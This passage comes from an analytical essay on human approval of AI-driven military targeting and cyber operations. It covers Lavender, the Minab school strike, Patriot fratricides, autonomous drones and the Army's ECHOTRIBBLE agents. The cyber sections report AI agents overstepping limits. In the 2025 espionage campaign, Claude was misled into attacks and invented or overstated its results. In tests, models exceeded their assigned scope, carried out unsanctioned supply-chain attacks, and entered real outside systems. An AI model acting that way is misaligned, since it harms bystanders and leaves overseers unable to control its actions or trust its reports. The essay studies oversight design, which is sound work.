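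Nobody can measure H precisely when it includes deaths, and the law of war requires constant care to spare civilians whatever the result of the calculation. The formula is more useful for finding the assumption that matters most. Two officers who disagree about a strike may find that they agree about the harm of a mistake and differ only on whether the vehicle will still be there in ten minutes.

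### When the delay is irreversible

If a missile defence crew waits until it is certain that an object is an incoming missile, the missile may hit a barracks first. Deaths there would be as permanent as deaths from a mistaken shot, so "wait when the effect is irreversible" can't serve as a general rule.

The formula can cover such cases. V becomes the harm that a successful interception prevents, and q approaches 1 because there will be no second chance. With p at 0.9, waiting is better only if a mistaken shot does more than nine times as much harm as the missile would. If the missile would kill 30 people, the mistaken shot would have to kill more than 270, so a crew with that evidence should usually fire.

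If p is only 0.5, the threshold falls to 30 deaths, and an airliner could easily carry more people than that. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado also believed they faced a missile. When a decision is urgent, waiting is more dangerous, but the identification is no more reliable.

Crews can do some of the checking before an attack begins. For example, they can close part of the sky to friendly and civilian aircraft, so that a mistaken shot there is less likely to hit anyone. They can also take reversible steps at once, while the evidence is still too weak for a shot. One such step is sounding a siren, since people who run to a shelter for no reason lose only a few minutes.

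Missile defence is a poor guide to less urgent decisions. In the convoy example, the trucks had parked and drone B was overhead again. The drone could follow them if they drove off, so the commander could ask someone to check the warehouse first.

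## Targeting when the system also engages

The commander in the convoy example can order another look because the software has only proposed a strike. Some systems also engage targets, by firing at them or flying into them. Before attacking, such a system has to settle the questions that analysts, lawyers and commanders would otherwise ask about that target, or rely on answers they gave earlier about targets in general.

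### One target from detection to strike

Suppose again that the software has mistaken a water tanker for a missile launcher.

| Step | A system that recommends | A system that acts | Errors people can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Draws a box around the vehicle in a drone's video | Sends a second drone to follow it | A false alarm, though the acting system has already used a flight |
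| Identification | Shows the label "launcher" and the images behind it | Adds the vehicle to the list of targets that weapons may attack | The wrong label, if someone checks another source before a weapon uses the list |
| Legal and collateral-damage review | Estimates how many civilians a strike would harm | Compares its estimate with a limit that people set earlier | A wrong count in the first case, a badly chosen limit in the second |
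| Approval | Waits for the commander | Proceeds if the target fits the commander's rules | Any error the commander notices in the first case, a bad rule in the second |
| Strike | Gives the crew the coordinates | Launches a weapon and guides it | Villagers arriving, if someone is watching and the weapon accepts an abort |

Identification matters most because the later steps rely on it being correct. A legal adviser asks whether the target is a military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The collateral-damage estimate of that harm is based on the weapon chosen and the people nearby. If everyone mistakes a water tanker for a launcher, the estimate can be accurate and the strike will still kill the tanker's driver.

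An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, imagines an officer with 90 seconds to authorise a strike and a legal adviser with 30 seconds to help. It proposes a short script in which the adviser first asks whether the unit's own evidence shows a lawful target "independent of the AI". That question could save the tanker, provided the unit has such evidence.

With an acting system, the commander still gives approval, but does so earlier and through a general rule, such as to strike any launcher in a certain valley before 18:00. The commander may notice that the valley contains a market road and change the rule, but never sees the tanker. The law does not clearly forbid this arrangement. According to Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, it holds commanders responsible for limiting civilian casualties but sets no explicit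 limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI.

### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli military database that, according to press reports, helped officers decide which people in Gaza to attack as militants. Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said it scored people by how closely their data resembled that of known militants and marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. Early in the war, reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, often just to confirm that the target was a man.

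The officers put the error rate at about 10%, based on a manual check of several hundred names. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people with little or no connection to a militant group. These are names on a list, so the figure doesn't show how many people the military attacked by mistake.

The officers also said that errors arose when a person had the same name as a militant or was using a phone that had once belonged to one. Confirming that the target is a man would catch a phone that had passed to a woman, but not one that had passed to the militant's brother. If the officers are right, reviewers who did this check perfectly would still have missed most of the wrong names.

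At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At ten minutes each, the same officer would need about three years, but 30 officers could finish in five weeks. A large army could have done the longer review, though it would have taken much more staff time.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It acknowledges that Lavender exists but calls it "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It says that its systems help analysts without replacing them, that analysts must examine each target independently, and that the reported figures are "baseless in fact". There are no public records of individual reviews that would settle the matter.

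The Cove argues that the military needed a clear procedure for human review whether officers took 20 seconds or 200, whether the error rate was 10% or 1%, and whether the list had 37,000 names or 3,700. That is true, but the numbers still matter a great deal for the people on the list. A 10% error rate on a list of 37,000 would mean errors about 3,700 people, while a 1% rate on a list of 3,700 would mean errors about 37.

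By either account, Lavender recommended and people approved. The dispute is over how much the approval involved.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The building had once been part of the naval base next door. Satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had a play area by 2017, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

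A US military investigation preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake, The New York Times (2026) reported in March. An American analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a tool not linked to the official target database. Others later reviewed the site several times without updating the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites reporting by the Los Angeles Times.

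The military's software also warned that some of its intelligence was old. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", according to sources quoted in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. A warning that someone can dismiss is weaker than a human checkpoint. If the software had blocked any target that lacked a recent check, somebody would have had to look at a new picture of the school or deliberately override the block.

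Time pressure is a weak excuse for not rechecking planned targets like this one. Rechecking each of the roughly 1,000 targets struck on the first day for an hour would have taken 25 analysts one working week, and a letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) notes that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

AI's role is much less clear. The Post reported that Maven suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked targets by importance as the military planned the campaign. But a former senior defence official told the newspaper that the site had probably already been on a target list. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officers and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans rather than AI.

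People also appear to have checked the target before the strike. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer who works with AI, writes in Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) that operators validated the target with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews. Fecteau thinks flawed intelligence was a more likely cause than AI, but doesn't give a source for the validation. If the validation happened as described, the reviewers either had an old picture or didn't recognise the school in a new one, and the public record doesn't show which.

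According to O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, more recent reports also mention over-reliance on AI, alongside old intelligence and ignored warnings. Both explanations could be partly right. People may have put the error into the database years earlier, and software that let staff process so many targets may have made them less likely to find it. By late November, the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

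Counts of the dead also differ:

- Iranian officials give at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to Yeung (2026), in *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*. Amnesty International also counts 156.
- Investigators for the United Nations counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.
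- Iranian state media gave a total of 168, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Cohen cites the same media for 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people.
- The Post, also citing state media, reported at least 175 in March.

One account gives 168 as the total, and another gives it as the number of children, so someone may have misread the figure. Iran did not give the UN investigators the access they asked for, so the discrepancy is harder to resolve.

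The UN team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a war crime because it was indiscriminate. The US State Department said it did not find the report credible. Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Lyngaas that an inquiry would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. A commander who bypassed a warning about that intelligence would have a harder time justifying that reliance than one who never saw the warning.

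The military's later findings may not have reached the people choosing the next targets. Cohen's sources say that Central Command let investigators interview only a handful of officers while strikes continued, and that by early July nobody had ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review. Either way, officers still using the database needed to know quickly which other entries were as old as the school's.

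### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system can recommend a shot or fire by itself. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires at a threat unless an operator stops it. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three airmen. A crew approved the shot at a British Tornado, and a battery fired automatically at a US Navy F/A-18.

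In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. Patriot's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria for these missiles were broad because they covered models from around the world, including many that Iraq was unlikely to have. The equipment that identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The Patriot crew also had a poor view of the wider air traffic because the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived.

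The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. It also thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged that Patriot had performed well against ballistic missiles, but that its mostly automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than skies full of friendly aircraft. Patriot had to engage few Iraqi missiles, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

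Suppose Patriot correctly identified nine real missiles and mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would mistake about four for missiles, so roughly 30% of its missile warnings would be wrong. In a test with equal numbers of missiles and aircraft, almost all of the same system's warnings would be correct.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, gives a broader explanation in *Patriot Wars* (2017), arguing that the Army automated the system without thinking enough about how this would affect its operators. They became monitors who had little to do for long periods and then had to recognise a rare mistake within seconds. Tests had revealed problems with Patriot's classifications years before the war, but training did not prepare crews to question those classifications. By this account, an operator at the console gives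 little protection unless the Army teaches them how the system fails.

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships, can also fire automatically. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes Aegis crews who write rules for which tracks the system may engage, test those rules repeatedly and choose among several levels of automation. They reserve the most automatic setting for attacks too large or fast for people to handle. These crews mainly decide in advance what the machine should do, whereas the Patriot crews in 2003 mostly had to judge their system's outputs as they appeared.

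Similar mistakes have happened on Aegis ships. The USS Vincennes, which killed 290 people when it shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, was an Aegis cruiser. In December 2024 another, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both aviators survived. Better preparation may reduce the risk, but these cases are too few and too different to show by how much.

### Comparing the cases

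| | Lavender | Minab | Patriot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Scored people as likely militants, according to the officers | Ranked targets in the campaign, but its part in this one is unclear | Classified aircraft and missiles, and fired in automatic mode |
| Last human decision | Approving a name, reportedly in about 20 seconds | Approving a planned target | Approving a shot in about a minute, or making an automatic battery ready |
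| What was wrong | A person's supposed links to militants | The use of a building | The identity of an aircraft |
| A check that might have helped | Finding out who now used the phone | A recent image, or the analyst's note from 2019 | Data from other radars and air controllers |
| Public evidence | Six unnamed officers and a denial | Leaks, images and outside investigations | Published official inquiries |

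These cases can't show whether systems that engage targets make more mistakes than systems that only recommend them, because the wars, targets and weapons all differed. The strike on the school killed far more people than the two Patriot shots, but mainly because of what the missiles hit.

The available figures don't give comparable error rates either. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%, but with so few engagements the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%. Lavender's reported 10% error rate is for names on a list. For Minab, the public doesn't know how many other targets on the same list were wrong.

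The cases also became known because something went wrong or because officers objected. Few people would hear about it if a reviewer in Gaza removed a man from the list, or if a Patriot crew recognised a friendly jet and held fire. These cases can therefore show how human review fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it works.

These cases show that a person can approve an attack without adding much independent evidence. In each case, the reviewer needed information from outside the system, such as the analyst's note about Minab, more than a few extra seconds to review its output.

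The two Patriot incidents offer the closest comparison between recommending and acting, since they involved the same equipment in the same war. The Tornado was shot down even though operators had to approve the engagement. In the F/A-18 incident, no approval was needed once the battery was ready, which left the operators little chance to correct their mistake. One incident of each kind is too few to calculate how much difference the approval step made.

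### Drones that finish the attack

Many drones combine the two arrangements. An operator chooses the target, and the drone then steers itself for the last part of the flight. A person still approves the strike, but does so before the drone takes over, and the scene can change after that.

Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 drone could keep pursuing a chosen target after losing contact with the operator, according to Just Security. Otherwise, an operator flew the drone until the final dive. Permission to finish an attack is much broader when the operator chooses the target from farther away. A drone moving at 90 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds, during which a person can walk about 28 metres. If the operator chooses the target when the drone is 15 kilometres away, the flight takes ten minutes, and that person can walk more than 800 metres.

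Ukraine used this kind of autonomy in Operation Spiderweb, its attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. According to Just Security, operators chose groups of targets on their screens. The drones could then adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision, and detonate on impact.

Parked aircraft on a military airfield are a favourable case for such drones because they are large and rarely move, and few civilians walk among them. The operation's success is therefore weak evidence of how the same software would perform on a road where a truck can pull in behind a bus. It is also unclear how much the drones chose for themselves. Just Security describes what they could do, but a drone with a good radio link may not have needed those capabilities.

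Ukrainian intelligence said that Russia deployed its V2U attack drone in February 2025 and that the drone could find, select and attack targets without an operator. If so, the last human decision may come even earlier, when someone chooses where to send it. This description comes from Russia's enemy, and it doesn't establish how often the drone has attacked something that no person chose.

A drone that tracks a target by its image can also switch to the wrong target, which a weapon following coordinates cannot do. If the suspected launcher drives under trees and a similar truck comes out, the drone may follow that truck, and nobody can correct it once the link is gone. A missile sent to the original coordinates would hit the trees, but it would also keep heading there if a bus stopped at that spot.

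Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, saw that second problem in the Minab strike. Matviyuk had no inside knowledge but told Military Times in March 2026 that it was "almost definitely a strike on the [given] coordinates". Matviyuk thought the main problem was how close the military site was to the school. A weapon that only follows coordinates depends entirely on the choice people made before launch.

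A force can limit what may change after the operator chooses a target. It can set a maximum time and distance, and program the drone to abandon the attack if it loses sight of the target rather than look for a substitute. Such limits would waste some drones, and the operator would have to know before launch where a drone that abandoned its attack was likely to come down.

### Reasons to let a system engage

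The strongest reason to let a system fire without approval for each shot is very short warning. A ship's crew may not have time to approve separate shots at 20 incoming missiles. If each approval takes ten seconds, the last comes more than three minutes after the first, and many of the missiles may have arrived by then. Automatic fire is easier to justify here than in an attack on a building because missiles carry no people, but Patriot systems have shot down friendly aircraft, so safety depends heavily on keeping those aircraft out of the area.

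Jamming is another reason to let a drone finish an attack by itself. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, often close to the target, where the drone flies low. A drone that loses its link and can't finish the attack alone may crash or miss. Some units instead control drones through a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but for short attacks it lets a person keep control until the end. Jamming is therefore a better argument for autonomy in a long-range strike than in an attack on a nearby trench.

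Self-guidance can also help drones hit what the operator chose. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need one or two drones for each hit instead of about seven, so fewer drones would fall on whatever is around the target.

That improvement helps only if someone has chosen the right target. More accurate guidance would not have helped the children in Minab, and would have made the driver of the misidentified tanker more certain to die. An army that reports a higher hit rate should therefore also report how often its officers had correctly identified what it hit.

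Some researchers want weapons to use their sensors to stop an attack. An Australian proposal from 2018, described in The Cove, would have weapons recognise and avoid protected objects and people signalling surrender. A person would still choose the target, and the software could only stop the attack. If a missile approaching Minab had carried a camera and software able to recognise a playground, it might have turned away from a building that had passed every earlier check.

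Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm in AI tools, "so they don't get them". An enemy could also exploit a weapon that can refuse to attack. If it refused to attack anything marked with a red cross, the enemy could paint one on a missile launcher, so the weapon's makers would have to decide how easily a person could override the refusal.

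## Cyber operations when the agent carries out the work

An AI agent that attacks a computer network usually has to go through other computers to reach it, and each one it enters may belong to someone else. Approving the target of a cyber operation therefore leaves more undecided than approving the target of an air strike, where the missile simply flies over the houses in between.

### Advice and action on a network

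The US Army already uses software that advises its network defenders. In the Army's *Speed as a weapon*, Captain Ryan Brown describes NimbusAI, a tool that finds possible threats in Army network data. The soldier then assesses each threat and decides how to respond, and nothing on the network changes unless the soldier acts.

Software can advise attackers or carry out the attack itself. Suppose a cyber unit has orders to disable the computer that schedules fuel deliveries for an enemy division. If the software only advises, an operator looks at part of the enemy's network, asks the software what to try next and types the command. If the software is an agent, the operator gives it only the goal. The agent explores the network, chooses which computers to break into and disables the one it identifies as the scheduler.

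Either system might mistake a hospital's delivery computer for the division's. An operator using the adviser has several chances to notice the mistake, for example when the first files on the screen list bandages instead of diesel. With the agent, those files go to the model, and the operator may see only the summary "delivery schedule found".

### Why approving each step is hard

A cyber operation has many steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it involves 32 steps and about 20 computers, and would take an expert about 20 hours. Each step is a milestone that may take many commands.

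Suppose each step takes 100 commands, or 3,200 in all. An officer could approve the work at several levels of detail. The times below are invented:

| What the officer approves | Approvals | Time for each | Total time | What can still go wrong unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each command | 3,200 | 1 minute | 53 hours | Commands that look harmless singly but do harm together |
| Each new computer | 20 | 10 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | A harmful command on an approved computer |
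| Each stage of the operation | 5 | 20 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | Entry into the wrong computer, if the agent's summary omits it |
| The launch only | 1 | 1 hour | 1 hour | Anything after the launch |

Approving every command would take more than twice as long as an expert would need to do the whole job by hand. Approving each new computer looks much more practical, but the officer needs some basis for each decision.

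Officers often lack a basis for judging an agent's request in a cyber operation because nobody has a full map of the enemy's network. Before an air strike, staff can study pictures of the target and the streets around it. In a cyber operation, mapping the network is part of the agent's job. An officer who has to approve entry into "server 14" may know only what the agent has just reported about it, so any mistake in that report misleads both the officer and the agent.

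Ownership is even harder to establish. An army may rent computing from a commercial cloud company, where one physical machine can run programs for both a fuel depot and a clinic. A contractor may connect a personal laptop to a military network. Hackers also work through computers they have already broken into, so an attacking machine may belong to one of their victims.

Even a small error rate adds up over a long route. If an agent judges ownership correctly with probability a, and it enters k computers, the chance that it enters at least one wrong computer is:

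1 − aᵏ

With 20 computers and 99% accuracy, the chance of at least one wrong entry is 18%. At 95% accuracy, it is 64%. If an officer reviews each new computer and catches 80% of the mistakes, the 18% falls to about 4%. These figures assume that the mistakes are independent, which is optimistic in one respect, because an agent that has entered a neighbouring company's network by mistake will probably find more of that company's computers next, so one mistake may lead to several wrong entries.

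### The 2025 espionage campaign

One group of attackers dealt with the number of steps by approving stages rather than individual steps. In September 2025, Anthropic detected the group using Claude Code, its AI coding tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. In a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the company said the attackers used AI "not just as an advisor, but to execute the cyber attacks themselves".

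Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in a cyberattack by itself, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The attackers had told Claude that it was helping a cybersecurity firm with defensive tests, and Claude had no independent way to check whether the computers' owners had agreed to the tests. A military agent would have a similar problem if someone told it that a wrong address was an authorised target.

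People still made the main decisions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that people chose the targets and stepped in at four to six critical points in each campaign. They approved the move from examining a network to breaking into it, the use of stolen passwords to get further in, and the choice of data to take. Between those points, Claude sent thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so people may have made other decisions elsewhere.

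Claude also overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks at the time.

Most of these mistakes were easy to discover, since a false password fails as soon as someone tries it. A mistake about who owns a server is harder to notice, because a clinic's server responds to commands just as an army's does. Spies lost little if the model entered the wrong company, so approving a handful of stages may have been enough for them. An armed force has legal duties towards that company, and the force's officers would need to know about the mistake before the agent disabled anything.

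### What agents could do by December 2026

A year later, newer models could break into a much better protected network with no human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, whose designers had not planted any route in. No model had completed "The Last Ones", a smaller and weakly defended network, until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

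Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), its network has separate parts for general work, administration and research. Each model started with a computer connected to the network but no passwords for it, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. The models received only that goal. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools.

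| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are a strong result, though a model that succeeds only about 75% of the time could occasionally do as well.

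Several conditions made the test easier than an attack on a real opponent:

- Automated protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI system was responding to the attack.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
- The testers had to switch off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment.

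AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with these models. But this setup is fairly realistic for a military hacking unit, which would need a model that did not refuse its requests. AISI thinks better supporting software, bigger budgets or a human guide could improve the results further.

Results are more mixed in tests on real software and hardware products. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% in each of these groups. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

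Zero Energy also shows how little of an agent's work a person could follow. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), or roughly 50 million words. Much of that was probably the same text supplied again at each step. But even if only one word in 100 was new, a person would need about 33 hours to read the new words, twice as long as the run took.

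The test measured whether the models could reach the research systems, but not whether they would avoid a bystander's computer on the way, because the whole network represented a single company. A commander who wants to use such an agent needs evidence on both questions.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

The US Army wants agents that can do this kind of work against its enemies. In an October report for the news site The Intercept, *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) described ECHOTRIBBLE, a project at Army Cyber Command. The command defends the Army's networks and attacks those of its opponents. Until now, soldiers have done most of the attacking themselves.

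According to the documents Biddle obtained, ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would navigate computer networks on their own, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". A question-and-answer document for companies says that the project is "primarily focused" on offensive missions and that neutralising could include "disabling the threat completely or temporarily, deleting the threat from the target".

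That definition covers both temporary disabling, which is often easy to reverse, and deletion, which may be permanent if the enemy has no backup. An officer who approves "neutralising" a computer without specifying which leaves an important part of the decision to the software.

*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an example from the Army's public slides of how the software might spread. Starting from one laptop, the software detects an iPad, a desktop Mac and a Windows machine on the same network, then builds a version of itself for each. If the laptop is in an enemy officer's home, the iPad may belong to the officer's child. The documents, as reported, don't explain how an agent would distinguish the child's device from the officer's, or what it should do if it could not.

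The role of human approval is also unclear. The project's public web page says that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". According to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), which summarises Biddle's article, the Army could set some "predefined triggers" for what and where to attack, but the agents must also be capable of "Self-Directed Behavior". These phrases would fit either a system that asks a person before every deletion or one that a person approves only at launch.

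Directive 3000.09 does not settle the question, because it excludes cyber tools. To judge the design, an outsider would need to know at least:

- whether a person must approve entry into each new device;
- whether deletion needs a separate approval from temporary disabling;
- what an agent does when it cannot identify a device's owner;
- how the Army can stop every copy.

Other requirements would make some of these approvals impossible. The Army wants the tool to work on "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to outside networks. An agent on such a system cannot request an officer's approval or receive an order to stop. Stuxnet's makers faced the same difficulty. ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would also report back as little as possible to avoid detection, so even a connected agent might rarely request approval.

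The agents would effectively destroy themselves after finishing their task, which would help limit their spread. But a copy that never found its target would not finish its task, so it would not destroy itself. A fixed expiry date would limit the damage from such a copy, as Stuxnet's did.

Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, told Biddle, "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" He gave the example of an enemy that had taken over an American water utility's computers and was using them to direct attacks. An agent pursuing that enemy might also disable the utility. Human hackers could make the same mistake, but a person who saw pump controls on the screen would have a good chance of recognising them.

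ECHOTRIBBLE is at an early stage. The Army received 65 written proposals, invited five companies to present theirs and picked one on 8 October. It had not yet awarded a contract when Stanciuc wrote on 20 October. In the slides, the prototype was planned for about 23 November, six months after the start of work. If it still takes six months, a prototype is unlikely before late April 2027. Pearl (2026), in *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries*, also found it unclear whether the Army had any working tool yet.

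The Army may add stricter rules in the contract or in secret orders. But Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions, including one about how it would prevent accidental damage. For now, the public evidence shows that the Army asked companies for very little human oversight, but not which decisions it intends to keep for people.

### Keeping an agent on its target

During companies' own tests, AI agents have broken into real outside systems, as Lawrence notes in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). A force therefore cannot rely on instructions alone to keep an agent to its authorised target. It also has to test how the agent behaves when the permitted route fails, and set limits that the agent cannot change.

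The available tests of whether models exceed their assigned scope give conflicting results. In one OpenAI test, a model faces a difficult or impossible task and can go beyond that scope. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0.0% of the time. But in September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with something that other people will install, as NotPetya's makers did with Ukrainian tax software.

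Both results could be right, because the model had different ways to break the rules in each test. A force that had seen only the first result would have been overconfident in buying GPT-6 Astra. It would be safer to test an agent on a copy of the intended network, with some unauthorised computers placed along the most convenient route.

Limits outside the model offer better protection, and how well they work depends on where the agent runs. If the agent stays on the unit's own computers and sends every command through one gateway, the gateway can refuse any address not on an approved list, keep a record and stop everything at once. When the agent finds a new computer, the gateway can hold its commands until an officer has looked at the evidence. In the earlier example, that would mean 20 approvals, adding about a fifth to the 15.4-hour run.

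If the agent instead runs as a copy on an enemy laptop, its commands no longer pass through the gateway. The list and the expiry date must be stored in the copy, where nobody can correct them. The copy can reach places that the gateway cannot and is probably harder to detect, but the unit loses its best means of supervising the agent. The choice between the two designs therefore deserves as much of a commander's attention as the choice of target.

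Neither design helps if the approved list is wrong. The US military struck the school in Minab based on an entry in its target database, and a list of network addresses can go out of date much faster than that kind of entry. An address that belonged to a fuel depot on Monday may belong to an online shop by Friday if the cloud company has reassigned it, so someone should check again who owns each address shortly before the agent changes anything.

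### Defending one's own network

Defence avoids some of these difficulties because a force usually owns the computers it defends, has at least a partial map of them and can switch its agents off. The case for letting an agent act alone is also stronger in defence, because an intruder may reach more computers while a person reads the warning.

An exercise by CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, shows the value of a quick response. Its testers attacked two infrastructure organisations at the same time. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), staff at one organisation disconnected affected computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. At the other, thousands of false alarms hid the real alerts and nobody responded. The testers read the security team's email to find out whether anyone had noticed the attack.

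At the second organisation, software that only gave warnings might have just added to the pile of warnings. An agent with permission to disconnect computers could have acted on the right warning, if it could identify it. But speed alone did not stop the testers, who eventually took over the main Windows network at both organisations and reached their most sensitive systems.

Disconnecting a computer is usually easy to undo, which makes it a reasonable action for an agent, but it can do harm until the computer is reconnected. Suppose an agent examines 10,000 alarms a day, of which ten are real. If it recognises nine of the real alarms and wrongly reacts to 1% of the false ones, it disconnects nine infected computers and about 100 healthy ones. If each mistake delays a clerk by an hour, many commanders would accept that to stop nine intrusions. They would think differently if one of the 100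 healthy computers displayed incoming missiles for an air defence crew.

A force can list such computers in advance and require a person's approval before an agent disconnects them. The list has to include computers that important systems depend on, such as the one that checks users' passwords. An enemy might also create false alarms to make the defender's agent shut down its own network.

Patching means changing software to remove a flaw. It can prevent an attack altogether, but a bad patch can break a working service, and an agent can install it everywhere within minutes. Suppose a patch would disable 2% of a force's 10,000 computers. Installing it on all of them at once would disable 200. Trying it first on 100 computers chosen at random gives an 87% chance of seeing at least one failure, but it leaves the flaw open on the other computers for a little longer. The trial will not reveal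 the problem if the patch breaks only an old type of radar computer and the sample contains none.

Army Cyber Command says it is introducing its defensive agents gradually. According to Lawrence, Task Force Lexington trains them in an isolated environment, where people check their work, and then lets them operate in the Army's own network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of the command, said in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* that "humans are all responsible for risk". Eubank said that, as of October, none of the agents had strayed.

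Eubank also plans to loosen the limits as the agents improve. Good results on narrow tasks would be weak evidence that an agent can decide when to disconnect a headquarters. The Army could test that ability by replaying past attacks and recording what the agent would have disconnected.

A separate Army effort, Project Griffin, is meant to let agents respond to attacks "in conjunction with a human operator", according to an official quoted by AFCEA, a military communications association. DefenseScoop reported that the Army has also asked companies for defensive agents that can distinguish threats from false alarms and keep a complete record of every action. Such a record would help staff reconnect the right computers after a mistake, as long as the agent cannot alter it.

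The agents give an enemy something new to attack. An Army official warned companies that vulnerable agents on the network would weaken its defences. An intruder who took control of an agent with permission to disconnect any computer could disconnect the others without breaking into them. One precaution is to let each agent disconnect only a few computers an hour without approval. The agent could still isolate an infected laptop quickly, but an intruder who controlled it could not use it to disconnect a whole base at once.

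## How pressure for speed turns recommendations into automatic action

A headquarters can go from requiring human approval for every recommendation to requiring it for none, without anyone deciding to make that overall change. When the software speeds up and reviewers fall behind, staff find a sensible way to reduce review and clear the backlog. A few months later, the reviewers fall behind again and staff reduce review further.

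### Three reviewers and 180 cases an hour

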